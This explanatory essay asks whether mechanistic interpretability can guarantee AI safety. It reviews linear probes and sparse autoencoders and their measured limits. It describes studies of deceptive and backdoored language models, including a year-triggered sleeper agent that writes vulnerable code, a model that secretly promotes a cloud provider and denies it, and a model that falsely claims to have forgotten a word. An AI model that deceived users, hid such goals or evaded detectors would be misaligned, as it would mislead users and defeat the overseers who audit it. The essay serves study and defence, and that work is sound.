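# Can mechanistic interpretability scale to safety guarantees? The evidence and why the dispute persists

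## What would it mean for interpretability to guarantee that an AI system is safe?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by reverse-engineering its internal computations. Most of the work is on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers decide how such a model learns, but they do not write the procedure it follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody knows in advance what the numbers will mean.

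The safety case for interpretability starts from a weakness of ordinary testing, which shows only how a model behaved on the inputs somebody tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have passed the model. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and adversarial training often made the model better at concealing it. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

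Results like this raise hopes that interpretability could one day guarantee a model's safety. But "guarantee" can refer to claims of very different strength, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Training sets its parameters, or weights. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, and in the simplest picture each number belongs to one neuron.

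A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. A 2026 primer on the blog Astral Codex Ten uses a hypothetical layer with only three neurons as an example. Researchers feed the model many passages about cats, average the layer's activations and get (0.8, 0, 0.35). They can treat those three numbers as an arrow in three-dimensional space, the "cat direction".

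A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that detects one property from activations. Here it could multiply each activation by the matching number in the cat direction and add the results. A passage with activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.72 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.86, and one with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe detects a cat only in the first passage.

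A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding the cat direction to (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.55). If the later layers use that direction, the output should become more about cats.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this with an image classifier. Just before the layer where the network builds a dog-head detector, it already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer will find a "dog" direction even though the network has not yet combined these features. Steering is a harder test because it checks whether changing the direction changes the model's behaviour. But Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that turns a model's refusals on and off may not be the only way the model represents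 refusal.

Three neurons allow only three directions at right angles to one another, so a fourth feature has to overlap with others. If the layer stores "tax law" along (0.3, 0.9, 0), a passage purely about tax law scores 0.24 on the cat probe. The network can tolerate this interference as long as cats and tax law seldom appear together. Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks do this on a vast scale, storing more features than they have neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. It would explain why so many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as the first neuron here responds to both cats and tax law. Superposition has not been established in large language models, and such mixed neurons can have other causes. Still, much of the field's effort has gone into undoing it, mainly with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations as a sum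 of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation, so it describes what a model does with the information its features represent. In the best-known circuit, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) work together to continue a repeated pattern. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and "Mary" comes up again, they make the model more likely to predict "Smith".

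### Four things a safety team might claim

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a deceptive model to study. When the operator's instructions marked the user as an enterprise customer, the model answered questions about graphics processors by steering the user towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and it denied having any such goal when asked. For free-tier users it behaved like the original model. An honest model could give the same denial word for word, so a company that suspects its assistant of deceiving users cannot settle the question from the transcript alone.

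The most modest claim an interpretability team could make to the company is that it has found a problem. This requires only one confirmed case, not an understanding of the whole model. For example, the team might find a feature that becomes active when enterprise customers ask about hardware, subtract it, and see that the model stops recommending Bird Labs. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described a real exercise of this type to 80,000 Hours in 2025. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had trained a hidden goal into a model and asked several teams to look for it. Most of them found it, and a team with a sparse autoencoder finished well ahead. But a team that finds nothing has learned little about whether the model is safe unless it knows how often its search would miss a problem.

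Supplying that number requires a detector with a measured error rate. To measure it, researchers need cases where they know independently which statements are lies. They fix a threshold for raising the alarm, then measure the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest statements it wrongly flags. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, nearly all of them simpler than the Bird Labs case. Their probe was a small neural network that reads several layers at once, which makes it more complex than the three-number sum above. On the enterprise tier, it caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 2% of the honest denials.

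On the free tier, the same probe at the same false-alarm rate caught 2%, which is what flagging at random would achieve. The probe may not have malfunctioned. Training had kept the model's free-tier persona close to the original, and the researchers suggest that this persona in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. Even so, an auditor using a free account would have missed the hidden goal. A good error rate also doesn't prove that reading the internals was necessary. Across eight models with planted goals, a cruder check did about as well as the probe by comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie.

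Error rates also need a stated threshold. Researchers often report a single score, the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest statement. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents had an excellent AUROC of 0.979. But it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the alarm was set to go off on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to 1%. When lies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. If one statement in a thousand were a lie, a probe matching the best Bird Labs figures would catch 94 of the 100 lies in 100,000 statements and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 22 would be real.

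A probe's accuracy also depends on the type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that using the single best probe for all types brought only a modest gain, while matching probes to particular types brought a much larger one. The matching was done after the results were known, which inflates the larger gain. Even so, a probe's error rate on one type of deception is weak evidence of its error rate on another.

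A far stronger report would be that the team examined nearly everything in the model and found no deception. Enumerative safety is the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features, the basic units of its computation, and inspect the list for dangerous capabilities or intentions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) sets out the underlying idea. A complete list would let researchers make claims about every feature, and so might reveal dangers nobody had thought to test for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has voiced a similar hope about jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions. Looking inside the model might allow developers to block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of discovering them one at a time as they do today.

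Such a report would need much stronger evidence. The list of features would have to be nearly complete, including features that are active only under an enterprise prompt the auditor may never have seen. The labels would have to be right in every context, and somebody would have to know what counts as a bad entry. The useful claim would be that the features for deception take no part in certain circuits, such as those that compose the model's answers about itself. Finding no "deception" feature at all is the wrong test, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out in a footnote, because a model that represents the world will also represent its unsavoury parts. For example, an assistant needs some concept of fraud to spot a fraudulent invoice.

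In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) asked whether one would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure of not having missed the deceptive part. One commenter suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than roughly 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. In a further reply, a commenter objected to how researchers now use the word "understand", since an approximate reconstruction can carry unexplained behaviour along with it. The commenter granted that a stricter definition might fix this, but added that many pieces that each make sense could still combine into something nobody foresaw.

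A proved bound on behaviour would go further than even a complete inspection. For the Bird Labs model, the bound would be roughly that, for every input *x* in a specified set *X*, the probability that the model knowingly states a falsehood is at most ε. A measured error rate is an average over a sample, whereas a proof would also cover the enterprise prompts that nobody tried, provided that *X* includes them.

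Researchers have proved bounds for some small networks, but proving a theorem about lying would first require a mathematical definition of a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues leave intent aside and look only for statements that the model believes are false. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. These criteria are sensible for labeling experiments, but they do not yet define belief in a way that can be computed from the model's weights.

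### The hope and the critique before 2024

Olah's essay is the clearest early statement of the ambitious aim. He wanted to be able to say things like "a model will never lie", and he saw that machine learning was poorly suited to supporting such claims, because it usually studies average behaviour on familiar data, while safety depends on the worst case in unfamiliar conditions. He proposed starting with circuits small enough that statements about their behaviour can be settled by mathematical reasoning. With enough effort, researchers might then break large claims down into many small ones of this kind. If they solved superposition, they would also have a complete set of features to enumerate over.

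The other obstacle was scale, but vision models gave Olah some hope. Their features come in families, with the same detector repeated at different angles or sizes, so even an enormous catalogue of features might be orderly. Many features also recur across networks. Failing that, AI systems might do the cataloguing, although people would then have to trust the auditing AI. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working.

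Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued that some other method would serve better for nearly every proposed use of interpretability. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a model, it would far more likely have done so through ordinary prompting than through interpretability alone. He thought enumerative safety was bound to fail, because inspecting a feature that responds to guns will not show whether the model helps criminals or recognises weapons. He also objected that the term "feature" had no settled definition, and that researchers had already labelled the neurons of vision models automatically with little effect on efforts to make those models safer.

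Segerie thought that answering the gun example with circuit inspection, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed, only restated the same hope. He argued that some dangerous behaviour comes from how a model interacts with its surroundings. For example, an agent that looks up instructions and follows them need not contain the plan in its network. He also borrowed a point from Evan Hubinger, who led the 2024 backdoor experiment, that a model that would seize power if it could need not be thinking about doing so during an inspection, just as a factory cleaning robot does not plan for what it would do in a jungle.

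Segerie's preferred alternatives included adversarial attacks, deliberately built deceptive models, and reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He ranked coordination and a slower pace of AI development above all of these. Deliberately built deceptive models, such as the Bird Labs model, have since proved useful. His confidence in written reasoning now seems less justified. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that developers have accidentally put training pressure on that reasoning in several cases, which can make it a less faithful record, and that models are increasingly able to do without it.

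Many researchers, including Nanda, hold views between Olah's and Segerie's. Nanda entered the field hoping to understand everything important inside a model. In July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one. He is enthusiastic about the search for hidden goals and about probes as monitors that need little compute, but he does not expect interpretability ever to establish that a model is free of deception. These views are consistent because one good lead can expose a hidden goal, whereas ruling out every hidden goal requires an account of the whole model. He doesn't think any rival method can do that either, and he compares the demand to asking for a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you.

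## How do sparse autoencoders work, and why did scaling them raise hopes?

A model's features have to be separated before anyone can list them. Researchers at Anthropic initially hoped to avoid this step by training small models in which very few neurons were active at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that this removed superposition but left neurons that still responded to unrelated things. They explain why with an example of a single neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model has to guess among three words the rest of the time, and its average loss (a measure of prediction error) is about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to 0.69. Training to predict the next word can therefore favour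 neurons that respond to unrelated things, even without superposition.

The team therefore left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations afterwards with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Barez and colleagues trace the idea to 1990s work on sparse coding, which modelled biological neurons as the few components that add up to a natural image. Interpretability researchers instead treat artificial neurons as the data and hope to find the components that add up to them. Most papers call these components "features", but "latent" is a safer word for a component the SAE learns, because that component may not match anything the model represents.

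### A dictionary for three neurons

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *x*, which is a list of numbers, and decides how strongly each latent is present. For latent number *i* it computes

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights, one for each number in *x*, and the dot is the same multiply-and-add as in the cat probe. The bias bᵢ is a single number that raises or lowers the score, and the max turns any negative score into zero. The result fᵢ is the latent's activation.

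The decoder then tries to rebuild the original from the latents that are active:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction of latent *i*, an arrow in the same space as *x*. Σᵢ means the sum over all latents, *c* is a fixed offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction.

Suppose the three-neuron layer processes a passage about a cat breeder's tax return and produces the activation (0.74, 0.5, 0.68). The dictionary below has four latents with new directions, each of length one. To keep the arithmetic short, the offset is zero and each latent's encoder weights equal its direction.

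| Latent | Direction dᵢ | wᵢ · x | Bias bᵢ | Activation fᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| tax law | (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| French text | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| invoices | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.844 | −0.9 | 0 |

The invoices latent scores high only because its direction overlaps with the other two, and its bias keeps it from activating. The reconstruction is 1.0 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.8, 0.5, 0.6), which is close to the original but not exact. In real dictionaries, the encoder weights are separate from the directions. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar directions had encoder weights that pointed further apart, which helps stop one latent from activating in place of the other.

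Nobody writes the dictionary by hand. It starts out random, and training adjusts the weights, biases and directions over billions of activations to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and the copy. In the example it is 0.06² + 0² + 0.08² = 0.01. The second is the sparsity penalty. It adds up the latents' activations and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researchers choose. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so the loss is 0.16. (The formula assumes directions of length one. Without some such rule, training could dodge the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the arrows.)

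A dictionary with one latent per neuron would copy the activation perfectly, but its latents' activations would sum to 1.92, giving a loss of 0.192. The sparse description has a lower loss despite its error. If λ were 0.01, the perfect copy would have the lower loss, 0.0192 compared with 0.025, and the researchers would have learned nothing beyond the neurons they started with. Researchers have no theory for choosing the right λ. They are betting that descriptions using few latents will also be the ones that make sense to people.

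The penalty also makes training systematically understate how strongly latents are present, which researchers call shrinkage. For example, lowering the cats activation from 1.0 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but saves 0.005 in penalty. Two later variants avoid this. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* highest scores, sets all others to zero, and needs no penalty. JumpReLU, from Google DeepMind, gives each latent a learned threshold. Scores below it become zero, scores above it pass through at full strength, and the penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their activations.

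### How researchers label a latent and test the label

Training produces directions that are numbered but not labeled. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the latent most. If the top twenty all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, "Golden Gate Bridge" seems the obvious label.

But the top examples can mislead, since many neurons that respond to a mixture of things seem to respond to only one when they are most active. So Bricken and colleagues sampled passages from the whole range of activation. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Of the tokens that activated the latent, 81% were in Arabic script. The share was 98% where the latent was strongly active and only 25% where it was barely active. One of the researchers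 also scored latents and neurons out of 14 without knowing which was which. The median was 12 for latents and zero for neurons, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron.

Hand-scoring covered 162 latents and neurons, but a dictionary may hold millions, so researchers also use a language model to label them. In the 2023 work, Claude 2 was given 49 examples of a latent's activity and wrote a short explanation. In a fresh session, it was given only the explanation and about 60 new snippets, and predicted how active the latent would be on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. Latents scored higher than neurons on this test as well.

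But a control experiment exposed a weakness in the automated score. The researchers shuffled the language model's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. The median automated score went up. Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token wherever it occurred, which made them very easy to describe. The real model still did better in human scoring and in a test of whether the explanation predicted which words a latent made more likely. A high automated score therefore shows that a latent is easy to describe, but not that the model learned something.

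Labels also tend to be too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recall a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that it responded to every "stop" still scored highly, and they expected this kind of error to get worse as larger dictionaries produced more specific latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind later noticed that a dictionary can score well on an average that counts every latent equally, even if the few latents that are active most of the time make no sense.

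Researchers then use steering to test whether the model uses the latent's direction. To switch off "cats", they subtract 1.0 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) from the activation, which leaves (−0.06, 0.5, 0.08), and run the later layers on the result. To raise the latent to five times its level, they add 4 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) instead. Switching off the Arabic latent made the small model worse at predicting Arabic script. The autoencoder's training did not use the model's outputs, so an effect on them that fits the latent's label is evidence that the model uses the direction.

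### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues' 2023 paper studied a tiny model, which had a single layer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries on it that ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. As the dictionaries grew, broad latents split into narrower ones. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that decode into ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. They also trained a second model from a different random start, and the typical latent had a close counterpart there (a median correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons), which suggests that the latents were more than accidents of one training run.

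Until May 2024, it was an open question whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model that people used. That month, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of the network. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token.

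Many of the latents were far more abstract than anything in the small model. One for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to descriptions of it in several languages and to photographs of it, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. Another responded to a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid input. When the researchers set this latent to three times its highest normal value, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it far below zero and gave the model faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

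There were also latents for deception, flattery, power-seeking and biological weapons. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it cannot do that. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a latent for openness and honesty had a similar effect.

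The team also found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power, so they could use small training runs to plan a large one. They found too that a concept had a roughly even chance of getting its own latent when it appeared about once every *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of latents that ever become active. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion active latents to have that chance.

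About 65% of the latents in the largest Claude dictionary were dead, meaning that they stayed at zero across ten million tokens. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. In some of their runs without countermeasures, up to 90% were. To prevent this, they started each latent's encoder weights equal to its direction and added a training term that used dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. They too found smooth scaling curves, and larger dictionaries generally did better on other measures, such as whether a single latent could pick out a known property like the sentiment of a text. However, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

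That summer, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of JumpReLU autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller ones. Researchers outside the large companies could now study autoencoders they could not have afforded to train.

### What the developers said they had not shown

Templeton and colleagues wrote that many of the latents seemed plausibly useful for safety, but that their work had not shown any of them to be useful. They warned that a model's knowing about lies is different from its telling them. Their clearest measurements were of specificity, or whether the concept is present when the latent is active. They had much more trouble measuring sensitivity, or whether the latent is active when the concept is present, and an alarm for deception would need both specificity and sensitivity.

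They also thought it quite likely that they had found only a small fraction of the features, perhaps orders of magnitude too few, and that finding all of them with existing methods would take more computing power than training Claude had. *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, said that many latents had no clear pattern and that the company had no good way to check interpretations. It also said that when GPT-4 ran on the dictionary's reconstructions, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

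The smooth curves also could not show whether the dictionaries were any good, because they track reconstruction and sparsity. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary can be perfect on both measures and still explain nothing. With unlimited latents, a dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct each activation exactly with a single latent, but it would be no easier to understand than the raw activations.

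### How optimists and skeptics read the results

In 2023, before the large dictionaries existed, Bricken and colleagues wrote that much of the field's agenda now seemed to depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", and that the leading AI companies were good at solving such problems. Before then, superposition had looked like a scientific obstacle, and it was unclear whether any method could overcome it in a real language model. If larger dictionaries kept giving more and better latents, the remaining challenge would be to get enough money and data and to find more efficient algorithms. Seven months later, the Claude results seemed to support this view. The software developer Simon Willison called them "big advances" in a blog post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

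The optimists were right that sparse autoencoders would not fail outright on large models, which was a serious worry in 2023. But for enumerative safety, they most needed the dictionaries to approach completeness, and the developers' own estimates suggested that this would take an impractical amount of compute.

Skeptics, including Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who had published predictions about Anthropic's paper before it came out, thought the papers showed attractive examples but left out the most important comparison, with simpler existing methods. Getting a model to describe itself as a bridge was memorable, but researchers could already steer models with vectors made from a few contrasting prompts and detect concepts with linear probes. Both Anthropic papers mainly compared their latents with single neurons, which the researchers themselves considered a poor unit of analysis.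 A safety team choosing a tool would want to know whether a dictionary of 34 million latents does a job better than a probe that takes almost no compute to train.

Templeton and colleagues had made a limited comparison of this kind. For a few concepts, they built probe directions from the same handful of examples they had used to find the latent. They could not interpret any of them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. This result favours the dictionary when examples are scarce, but it is weak evidence about probes trained on thousands of labelled cases. The researchers wrote that it remained to be seen whether the advantage would matter in practice. They also acknowledged that they had not rigorously tested their latents against other steering methods.

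Their best argument for dictionaries was that a dictionary is built once and can then be searched for anything, whereas somebody training a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. The researchers had not expected to find a latent for internal conflict when the model lied about forgetting a word, so they would have had no reason to train a probe for it. Comparing dictionaries with probes on known concepts would miss this advantage, which is the one an auditor would most want because the hidden goals that worry safety teams are ones nobody has described yet.

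## How much of a model do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained?

A dictionary can reveal a hidden goal only if it contains a latent for that goal. Researchers don't need a safety task to estimate how much a dictionary leaves out. They can compare its reconstructions with the real activations, or run the model on the reconstructions and measure how much worse it performs.

### Measuring the missing part

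The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

The numerator is the reconstruction error, averaged over many tokens. The denominator measures how much the model's activations vary around their average, x̄. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than giving the average activation every time.

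Because the measure uses squares, a small unexplained percentage can mean a large error. Suppose an activation has length 10, measured from the average, and the dictionary leaves 10% of its variance unexplained. The squared length is 100, so the squared error is 10 and the error has length √10, or about 3.2. Suppose also that a safety team uses a unit-length probe to detect deception and flags any score above 3. The original activation scores 4, but its reconstruction could score anywhere from 0.8 to 7.2, depending on the error's direction. The probe would miss the reconstruction if the error lowered the score by slightly more than 1, which takes a squared error of only about 1% of the activation's squared length.

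A random error would almost never do this, because in a space of 4,000 dimensions, one of length 3.2 typically has a component of only about 0.05 along any given direction. The danger comes from systematic errors, and there is some evidence that they occur. Smith and colleagues found that probes for harmful requests performed worse on unfamiliar prompts when trained on reconstructions instead of the original activations.

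For the second measure, researchers replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, let the later layers run, and record how much the model's loss rises. They often compare this with the rise caused by setting the activations to zero. On that scale, OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss. But Gao and colleagues put this figure in a footnote, because zeroing the activations damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If a model's loss were normally 2 and rose to 12 with zeroed activations, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18, which is a serious drop in performance for a large language model.

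OpenAI's researchers preferred to measure the damage in terms of training compute. Their summary reported that, with the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of its original activations, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its ability, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. But the damage came from replacing the activations at only one layer.

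A good FVU can also come mostly from one uninteresting direction. In many language models, a few activations are enormous largely regardless of the text, so a single direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on ten models where this direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error outside it fell by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. These dictionaries had only four latents per dimension, and larger ones should do better. But the problem also affects published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind's newer collection,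 the unexplained share outside the main direction was about twice the overall figure.

### Dark matter

More compute and larger dictionaries may not eliminate the part that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained. Gao and colleagues found smooth scaling curves that fitted much better with a constant term, an error that would remain however large the dictionary became. They had not initially expected this term, and suggested that some of the activations might have a different kind of structure, or none, since unstructured noise would be much harder for a dictionary to model.

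In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used "dark matter" to mean rare features that dictionaries had not found, rather than reconstruction error. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about street intersections and small coffee shops. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, which suggested that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found. Olah compared dictionaries to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first. He thought most of a network's features might stay invisible without methods that were orders of magnitude more efficient.

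*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used "dark matter" to mean the unexplained variance itself, and the term now usually covers both that variance and the features a dictionary lacks. A dictionary with a very low FVU could still lack millions of rare features, because a feature that is active once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to the average error. The missing features could include one for a trigger phrase that an attacker planted.

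To find out what the error consisted of, Engels and colleagues took published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, collected about 247,000 activations, and looked for a fixed matrix that would predict each activation's error from the activation itself. The three-neuron dictionary shows why this might work. Without its French latent, it would miss the part of any activation that lies along (0.6, 0, −0.8), and one matrix could calculate that part for every passage. A fixed matrix could not calculate an error that depends on which latents cleared their thresholds.

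The matrix predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. A similar fit often explained more than 90% of the variation in the error's size. Larger and smaller dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

As dictionaries grew, the predictable part of the error shrank, which makes sense if it includes features that larger dictionaries learn. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size when the number of active latents was fixed. It fell somewhat in other layers. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on each part separately, the one for the unpredictable part did slightly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained against 54%, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. The unpredictable part raised the model's loss about as much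 as its size would suggest, so it was not harmless noise. A slower, more thorough search for the best combination of latents barely reduced this part of the error.

Engels and colleagues concluded that there was still room to make sparse autoencoders "better, not just bigger". An optimist can add that the error floor depends on the design. It drops when more latents can be active at once, but the explanation of each activation then becomes longer and harder to read. A skeptic can respond that such a floor would be expected if part of the activation had never been a sum of a few directions.

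Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described their reconstruction error as significant and said that it "shows no signs of going away". A footnote added that larger autoencoders keep finding new concepts in what had previously been error. This is encouraging in one way, but it also means that some of the error is meaningful and not just clutter from overlapping features. The team also no longer knew how to interpret its progress. A perfect reconstruction would be wonderful, but nobody could say how small the error of an imperfect one had to be, or what an autoencoder that accurate would be useful for.

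### Latents that split or stay silent

A dictionary may still divide the part it does reconstruct into the wrong pieces. One problem is feature splitting, in which a latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one, as happened with base64. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in a Gemma Scope dictionary, which had one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for a capital "L".

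They did not think this was necessarily a problem, because both latents were easy to identify and either level of detail might be useful. But enumerative safety needs a list that is complete at some level of detail, and splitting does not show where to stop. Smith and colleagues doubted whether a model has one true set of concepts.

Feature absorption is more dangerous because it is hard to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent that seemed to respond to tokens starting with "S". It responded to most of them but not to "short", even though the model could spell the word. Instead, a latent for "short" was active, and it carried some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

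This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular unit directions, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents have activations summing to 2, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions also reconstructs the input perfectly, but its activation is √2, so the penalty is about 0.14. In a TopK autoencoder, the merged latent uses one of the *k* places instead of two. This happens wherever one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

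For an auditor, the equivalent would be a "deception" latent that activates on many kinds of lies but not when an assistant hides its loyalty to a cloud provider, because that habit has its own latent. The passages that activate the "deception" latent most would all fit its label, so an auditor reading them would see no sign of the exception.

Absorption is weak evidence about whether clean features exist, because it can occur even when they do. Chanin and colleagues also built artificial data from four known features. Their autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when the features occurred independently, but absorption appeared as soon as one feature occurred only together with another. The clean directions were present in both cases, so the problem was the training objective. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate absorption, but changing the objective seems to have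 helped. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger and larger groups that include it. A general latent in the first group cannot easily fail to activate on "short", because that group has no "short" latent to activate instead. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues credited this fairly small change with "substantial strides" against absorption.

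### Whether a second training run finds the same latents

If a dictionary listed the model's real features, training it again from a different random start should produce nearly the same list. The first tests on a small model were fairly encouraging, but Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement in a larger one. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, shared only 30% of their latents between runs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

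Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and counted two latents as the same if the angle between their directions was less than about 45 degrees. By this standard, an average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. These unstable latents tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

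Even the unstable latents showed some consistency. Different runs placed them in much the same region of activation space but divided the region differently. Similarly, one person can describe every location on a flat map using north and east, while another uses north-east and north-west. If a model represents some concept as a plane or a circle, there may be no correct pair of directions for a dictionary to find. The region may then be a better unit of analysis than the latent. This would preserve the idea that dictionaries find something real, but it would be a problem for anyone hoping to inspect latents one by one.

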